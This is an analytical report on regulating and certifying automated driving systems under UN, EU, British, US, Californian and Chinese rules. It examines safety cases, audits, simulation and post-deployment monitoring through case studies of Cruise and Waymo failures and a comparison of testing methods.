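The January 2026 draft required the ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", not cause collisions and obey traffic law, according to comments to NHTSA from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers. Changes between April and the June vote were mostly to numbering, cross-references, fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

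The scope of a flat ban on causing collisions depends on how terms such as "road user" are defined. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group left the question for a later meeting.

The UN's "competent and careful driver" is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons. It is close to the British examiners' "safe and competent driver", but DVSA trains its examiners to apply that standard consistently, and nobody has yet done the same for the UN standard. The Alliance complains that the text does not define the baseline or specify how a manufacturer would show it has reached it.

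On 31 May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on this, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The manufacturer would explain how it interpreted the standard for its system and how it applied it, taking account of differences between countries. It could use a reference driver, such as Waymo's NIEON or the model drivers in Regulation No. 157, or a "behaviour-based" approach. The second option presumably means describing how a good driver behaves, for instance in keeping a safe gap, and checking the ADS against that description. Under a later revision, also on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers could combine approaches and should take care when selecting and processing any data on human drivers.

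The choice of approach could decide which crashes a manufacturer must prevent. The Japanese model driver fails to avoid some crashes that real drivers avoided. A manufacturer that adopted this model could treat crashes in such cases as acceptable, while one with a faster-reacting model might have to prevent them, and both would claim to have met the same legal standard. An authority can reject a lenient choice, but the guidance gives it few grounds for doing so. The guidance is also not binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, after the regulation has taken effect.

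### An audited safety management system

Before anyone assesses the car, the manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system, meaning company processes that keep the self-driving system safe from design to retirement. Outside auditors check these processes.

According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, auditors look for a safety policy that states the company's principles and objectives, recognises the risks of the work, sets out who is responsible for safety, and explains how the company involves its staff. They also check that people who make safety decisions have suitable qualifications and experience, that training plans exist, and that safety information can be shared inside and outside the company.

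The audit is close to Smith's idea of judging the company that does the driving instead of the car. It can uncover problems that no road test would, such as an engineer who has found a fault and has nobody to report it to. The Alliance objects that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of performance, and that outside reviewers cannot remove the subjectivity. That is true of the audit on its own, since a well-organised company can still build a car that drives badly, but the rules also require a safety case.

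The European Commission has already proposed changes to the audit rules. In October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed an amendment that would harmonise the audits so that countries could recognise each other's certificates. Another would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It is surprising that the existing rules do not require such a plan, because shared faults are one of the main ways an ADS differs from a human driver.

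### The safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 30 mph. The main claim in its safety case is that they are at least as safe there as competent and careful drivers. To support it, the company has to establish several narrower claims:

- The company's list of scenarios covers what happens on those streets.
- The taxi handles each scenario well enough.
- It notices when fog or a closed road takes it outside its ODD.
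- It can then stop somewhere safe.

The evidence for the second claim might include 5,000 simulated cases of a pedestrian stepping out and 100 track runs with a dummy. In the argument, the company explains why this evidence is enough. If all the track runs took place in dry weather, for example, it has to explain why its simulator is reliable for wet roads.

A reviewer can challenge any step in such an argument, which is impossible with a test score alone. But a case with many steps can be weaker than it looks. If the main claim depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

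The manufacturer also decides how much testing to do, subject to the assessor's agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission proposed on several such points in spring 2026. To judge whether the scenarios cover enough, a manufacturer could consider the operating environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together, because none of these is a reliable measure alone. For tests of the fallback response, the Commission removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and why that number was enough. People who take part in tests as users of the system should not all be engineers, and the Commission encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants.

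### Credible simulators

The rules require testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Simulation will probably supply most of the test cases because it is faster and safer, so the safety case depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

The manufacturer therefore has to show that its test environments are credible. A June 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the purpose of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. The Alliance calls the credibility requirements extremely prescriptive because some of them cover the qualifications of the people who work on the simulations.

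The Michigan results support the case for detailed records, because the published accounts do not explain why four of Autoware's verdicts changed, and an authority would need to know why before approving a car on such results. The Alliance makes a better point when it says that the rules never define how much validation is "sufficient". Without a definition, a manufacturer could stop testing early, or continue for years out of caution without knowing whether it had done enough.

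The Commission's guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, but neither the manufacturer nor an outside test organisation would need accreditation to it.

### The authority's own tests

An assessor can also run confirmatory tests to check the claims in the safety case. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the assessor chooses scenarios to suit the system, its ODD and the safety case. The scenarios can be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Those at the edge or outside are useful because a system must recognise its limits, and the manufacturer may have concentrated on conditions within them. The assessor may also test in simulation, which takes less time but is a weaker independent check if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator.

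A crash during these tests does not automatically mean failure. SAE International proposed guidance that would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision in confirmatory tests or its own road tests. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. A British examiner fails a learner who causes a crash and does not ask for an explanation. With a self-driving car, an explanation is useful because the manufacturer can correct the fault in every car, though it might correct only the specific case that the assessor tested.

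Confirmatory tests can show that a safety case is wrong, but they provide little evidence that a car is safe. Even if an assessor ran 30 randomly chosen cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be one case in ten under the rule of three.

### Monitoring after approval

The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a US non-profit that tests products, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on critical and other significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data so that investigators can find out what the ADS was doing.

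The Alliance argues that the reporting thresholds are too low. In the draft, an injury counted if someone needed "medical attention", which in its view could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. Damage counted if the vehicle needed towing, but a light knock that breaks a sensor may make an automated car undrivable. Low thresholds reveal a change in safety much sooner because they capture more frequent events. However, the resulting counts are hard to compare with those for human drivers, who do not report such minor injuries and whose cars have no lidar to break.

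Authorities want to detect danger before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on "leading indicators", such as following too closely, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded human driving. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance to the car in front correctly ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

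Because crashes are so rare, an indicator of about this quality would mostly give false alarms. It could flag 80% of crashes but also 20% of normal driving. If each stretch of driving were a mile long, a human driver with an average crash record would set it off about 60,000 times for every police-reported crash. It is probably more useful for detecting changes across a whole fleet, such as cars following other vehicles more closely after a software update.

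### Why the rules have no simple pass mark

According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The representative co-chairs the group that drafted the rules.

There are good reasons to rely on a safety case. The same rules have to cover a lorry on a motorway and a taxi in a city centre, and one set of tests would not suit both. Developers can also prepare for any fixed test. Crash records can't be used for a new system because it doesn't have one yet. The manufacturer can revise a safety case after each software update. Consumer Reports considers this a strength of the draft, because safety claims have to stay valid as the system changes.

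The need for agreement between governments probably also influenced the text, because they can agree on the structure of an argument more easily than on a number. The text had to suit both type approval and US self-certification. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article from the US law firm Sidley, says the text took roughly ten years to finalise.

### What critics fear

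The manufacturer knows far more about its system than any reviewer does, and it chooses what to put in the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that under US self-certification, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and it wants NHTSA to evaluate them or require independent experts to do so.

Even an authority that reviews every safety case may not be able to judge them all properly. The Alliance warns that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of complex situations. It has an interest in saying so because it wants regulators to stay out of companies' internal processes. Consumer Reports, which has the opposite interest, says the human-driver standard is insufficient without objective criteria. If both are right, an assessor will have to judge a very technical argument without a clear measure to apply.

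The 1958 agreement makes a weak review more serious because other countries have to accept the resulting approval. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive another country's approval also have one of the powers in the regulation. The UK replied that only the authority that grants the approval has it. A manufacturer could therefore take its safety case to the authority it expects to be least demanding. Common guidance and comparable audits would reduce this risk, but governments have adopted neither so far.

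In October 2026, Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to deciding how to drive. A reviewer cannot easily see why such a model made a decision, reproduce what it did or trace the cause of a crash. The manufacturer can still test the model's behaviour, but it cannot support its safety case with separate claims about perception and planning. Japan proposed identifying the issues before discussing any amendments.

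The text has gaps as well. The UK pointed out in October that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions match no requirement. The drafting group has also left remote assistance, in which staff advise a car from a distance, for later. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

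The safety case is still more than a formality. A manufacturer that has to explain in writing why its evidence is sufficient may find gaps it would otherwise have missed, and investigators can use the document as evidence against it after a crash. How much protection the safety case gives before a crash will depend on whether assessors have the staff and confidence to refuse approval.

### The European Union and Great Britain

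The EU already had similar rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which provides for type approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios to consider, the assessment of simulation tools and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. It originally applied only to small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year.

The competent and careful driver standard sets no number, but a footnote in the 2022 text suggests that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. They may use another measure. At an average of 25 mph, the target is one death per 250 million miles, about 2.7 times the distance Americans drove per death in 2025. By the rule of three, demonstrating it on the road would take 750 million miles without a death, which Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 34 years to drive.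 At least before launch, a manufacturer that adopts the target can therefore only argue that its cars meet it.

A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, changes the assessment procedures and adds separate technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Covington expects the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its own system soon, and manufacturers would then need approval under that regulation to sell Level 3 and higher vehicles in the EU.

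Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim goes beyond the UN standard, because a car could drive well and still make roads more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers off trains. The Act also makes a named company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

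### The United States, California and China

The US government voted for the global technical regulation but cannot easily turn it into a federal standard. The Alliance points out that US law requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can tell whether they comply. The phrase "competent and careful" does not meet either requirement. Traffic law is another obstacle, because states and cities write it and it often calls for judgement.

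NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance for now. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on a new edition of the guidance, which may have chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, behavioural competencies and testing methods. Comments close a year later. US companies may therefore write the same documents as their foreign competitors, but no federal authority will have to approve them.

The binding federal requirements are still self-certification and crash reporting. NHTSA is seeking to streamline the crash-reporting requirements and renew them for three years. Consumer Reports and IIHS want companies to also report the miles they drive with the ADS switched on. NHTSA says it has studied how 81 of its vehicle standards could apply to automated designs. That work should help with cars that have no steering wheel, but it doesn't address how well a car drives.

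States fill part of the gap. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, compared ten jurisdictions as they stood in January 2026 and sorted most of them into three groups:

| Approach | Examples | What a company needs before driverless operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legal requirements | Georgia, North Carolina | Compliance with federal standards and traffic law, registration, insurance |
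| Self-certification to the state | Arizona, Washington | The same, plus a plan for dealing with the police, a declaration to the state, and reporting |
| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | The same, plus permission from an authority |

Requirements vary widely within the groups. Texas has required a permit only since September 2025 and asks for relatively little. The District of Columbia still requires a safety driver, so its permit does not yet allow driverless operation.

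California has the most elaborate system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the utilities commission. Permission covers only the ODD the company has certified, and changes can require further approval.

China is writing a more detailed mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. China's representative said in January 2026 that it builds on the draft global regulation and adds provisions to fit the national system (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The added detail may make the standard easier to enforce than the UN text, but also easier to design for.

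### Where a driving test survives

None of these regimes lets an ADS qualify by passing a driving test alone. The EU regulation comes closest, because its annex on compliance includes a list of tests. When the Commission published the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests mostly examined how the automated vehicle dealt with other vehicles, although the rules also covered city streets. Such a list could miss a weakness like Autoware's, which stopped for pedestrians at a crossing but hit them elsewhere.

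The "self-driving test" in the British Act is a legal definition. A vehicle satisfies it if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act does not specify how to establish this, and a drive with an examiner would provide at most part of the evidence.

California's permits resemble human licensing in a different way, because a company moves from supervised to unsupervised driving. It must complete 30 days of driving on the state's roads before it can get a deployment permit from the utilities commission. The permits also restrict cars to a certified ODD, like the provisional licence that Sivak and Schoettle proposed. But the 30 days are practice, and the state doesn't require the car to pass a driving test at the end of them. Cars can pass or fail Beijing's graded tests, though passing the early grades only admitted them to supervised trials.

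The United States has no such test at federal level, although Liu has proposed one. The public might well support one. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The UN rules require the manufacturer to provide evidence of the same ability, but as part of its safety case and with tests that it has largely designed itself.

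## Which failures did tests and crash records miss?

Driverless taxis on US roads have failed in ways their developers did not foresee. Official records of several of these failures are detailed enough to judge whether a driving test, a crash record or a set of scenario tests would have given any warning.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

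A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop when something goes wrong. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the Cruise car pulled over for this reason, without detecting the person beneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars the month after the crash and told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

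According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi had several ways to avoid hitting the woman, but its software did not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit her. After that impact, the software lost track of her. A camera had her legs partly in view during the dragging, but the software did not detect them. Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a simple rule that, after hitting a pedestrian, a car must wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to move.

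A collision fails a case in Michigan's licence-style test and ends a lap in its crash-rate test, so neither covers what the car does after a collision. Driving tests for people don't check this either, because examiners can assume that a learner who had just run someone over would stay put. A scenario test with a dummy under the car would have been cheap, but someone would have had to anticipate the situation.

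A crash record would have revealed this failure too slowly. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. The record would then include it as another serious-injury crash started by a human driver, without listing the dragging separately.

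Cruise also failed to volunteer information about the dragging to regulators. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the contractors who staffed remote assistance seem to have known about it almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Outside investigators hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. These problems could not have shown up in any test of the car, but an audit of the company might have found them.

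### Driving past school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. A learner who drove past one in a road test would fail.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the combination of the two could make a car slow or stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's signals were still active.

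Most cars had the new software by mid-September. The first known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, came on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and identified the cause. They installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then police or school authorities had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, though there had been no collisions. In December Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

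The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

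Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another incident on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. It counts 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These totals cannot be complete, because an NHTSA e-mail, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), shows that Austin's schools had already documented 19 by 24 November 2025.

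St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation. The bus in the January incident had cameras aimed at passing traffic. Education Week (2026) found that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, but this is weak evidence unless its buses were also recording.

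Waymo's injury record stayed good throughout because nobody was hit, but this was weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. With no collisions in the 12 cited incidents, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision each time a car passes a bus is still 22%.

It is also unclear whether human drivers do better. Austin's schools recorded thousands of such violations in one school year, most of them by people, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. A fair comparison would need the number of school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, which nobody has published. Doing better than the average driver would still not meet the UN standard, because a competent and careful driver does not pass a school bus with its signals on.

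A licence-style test could have caught the original fault if the examiner had staged a school bus and kept it there long enough, rather than moving on once the car had stopped. None of Michigan's 14 situations involves a school bus. The test date would also have mattered, because a car that rightly passed in July 2025 would have become unsafe around buses by mid-September. Even a good test of the car would have missed the cause of the January incident, since the car stopped correctly and a remote worker gave the wrong answer. To find that cause, a tester would have to examine the remote staff as well, preferably without their knowledge.

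### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars stood in the road until someone answered.

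The arithmetic of such a queue is unforgiving. Suppose a city has 800 taxis, and 20 remote staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If each taxi normally asks once every two hours, about seven requests arrive each minute, and a taxi rarely waits. Now suppose that the lights go out and each taxi needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. That would be 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The queue grows until each taxi waits about 10 minutes for every 10 minutes it drives, so at any time around half the fleet is standing still. (These numbers are invented. Waymo's own staffing and request rates may have been quite different.)

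A tester who sent one car to a junction where the traffic lights were out would have seen it pause briefly and then cross, which is a pass. The failure appears only when hundreds of cars need help from the company's staff at once. Scenarios normally cover the traffic around one car but not how busy those staff are, so adding more ordinary scenarios would not have found the problem. The company needed to simulate the whole service under load, as operators of telephone exchanges and power grids do.

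Crash statistics record almost none of the harm caused by self-driving taxis that get stuck at junctions. A stuck taxi seldom injures anyone, but it delays the traffic behind it, which in a blackout may include fire engines and ambulances.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or flood could still cause a similar rush of requests for other reasons.

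### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

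If those speeds are right, the car reacted well, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But Waymo's comparison covers only the reaction, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

A slightly lower approach speed could have made a large difference. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of the speeds. Braking from 17 mph to 6 therefore takes as much road as stopping completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. If the car had been going 16 mph when the child appeared at the same distance ahead, and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped at about the point of impact. At 12 mph it would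 have needed a little over half that distance to stop.

The calculation shows that comparing the car with a model driver who approaches at the same speed leaves out the choice of speed, which may have been the most important decision. It uses Waymo's own figures, and it doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless, because drivers can't slow to a crawl beside every parked car.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported in March that the NTSB was also investigating this crash and the Austin bus incident, and had released preliminary findings on both.

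Waymo's scenario library already included pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, so it would almost certainly have covered this situation. The car might well have passed such a test, because it hit the child at a lower speed than the model driver would have. In a crash-rate comparison, the incident adds one minor injury to a record with far fewer injured pedestrians than the human benchmark. A human examiner might have done better, because an examiner can fault a learner for driving too fast past a school even if no child appears.

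### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April, five Waymos did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Then on 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

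Waymo's explanation resembles the one it gave for the school buses. It said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software in June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

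Incidents involving closed lanes continued after the correction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Three of the cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On another Bay Area freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding traffic back.

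California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles but had no final remedy as of late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

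These failures came in clusters. If the 13 incidents in spring had been independent and spread at random over the 38 days from first to last, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would be about one in two million. More likely, cars with the same software kept arriving at the same closure. The mileage formulas do not account for this kind of shared fault.

Waymo's published crash comparison could not have revealed that its cars were entering closed lanes at roadworks, because it leaves out freeways and no crash followed. A driving test that included roadworks could have. The 2012 Nevada test included some, and a person had to take over from the Google car there. But testing one layout of cones would not have been enough. Waymo's engineers had studied 13 real incidents before they wrote the June correction, and their cars still entered closed lanes in October.

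Another November recall concerned junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations are hard for software because driving is partly social. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to slow traffic, before meeting one in California. Hogan still knew to stay behind the police, as an examiner can rely on a learner to do.

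### What each method misses

| Failure | Licence-style test | Crash-rate comparison | Scenario tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | Misses it, because the test ends at the collision | Too rare to show up in time | Catch it only if a case continues after the impact |
| School buses | Catches the software fault if the bus stays long enough and the car retakes the test after updates | Misses it, because there were no collisions | Catch the software fault on the same conditions, but not the remote agent's mistake |
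| Power cut | Misses it, because it tests one car | Misses it, because stationary cars rarely hurt anyone | Miss it unless they simulate the fleet and its staff |
| Child in Santa Monica | Could catch excessive speed if examiners mark caution | Records one minor injury | May pass the car for reacting faster than a model driver |
| Closed freeway lanes | Could catch it with varied roadworks | Misses it, because it leaves out freeways and there were no collisions | Catch the layouts that someone has listed |

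Comparing crash rates works least well for dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone and for harm other than crashes. Driving tests and scenario tests can catch dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, but they depend on what the tester thinks to stage, and they usually examine one car, not the company behind it.

Several of these failures also came from behaviours that engineers had added for good reasons. Cruise's taxi was getting out of traffic, Waymo's cars were making way for buses or avoiding freeway hazards, and the cars in the blackout were checking before they crossed. Each behaviour could have passed its own test, but it caused trouble when the software applied it in the wrong circumstances or when too many cars used it at once. Testers who stage one hazard at a time will tend to miss such problems, so they should also combine hazards that call for opposite responses, such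 as a stopped school bus with an ambulance approaching from behind.

A car can also detect a hazard but fail to respond safely. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because on faster roads they might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Those cars could have passed a vision test of the kind Cummings proposed.

### What monitoring and recalls corrected

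Monitoring found the school-bus fault fairly quickly, and Waymo corrected the software in every affected car within 56 days of the first known incident. It dealt with the problem at junctions where people direct traffic before filing the recall.

Crash reports did little to reveal the school-bus failures. Waymo's own monitoring flagged the first incident, and cameras on buses recorded others. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a single media report about a bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. A regulator that required only crash reports would have to rely on the company, the press or passers-by with cameras to learn of failures like these.

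A recall corrects the cause that engineers have identified, but the same failure can have other causes. The November 2025 correction stopped the software from prioritizing an unobstructed road over staying still for a school bus, but it could not stop a remote agent from misreading a picture. About three months after the June 2026 correction for roadworks, cars were entering closed lanes again. Official investigations are slower. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months, and by then the cars will probably be running different software.

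The most dependable remedy was to shrink the ODD. Waymo's cars cannot enter a closed freeway lane if they are not allowed on freeways, whatever is wrong with the software. Waymo shrank the ODD voluntarily in April and May, and lifted each restriction once it judged the problem solved. In November the DMV imposed its own restriction, so in California Waymo can no longer decide alone that a problem is solved.
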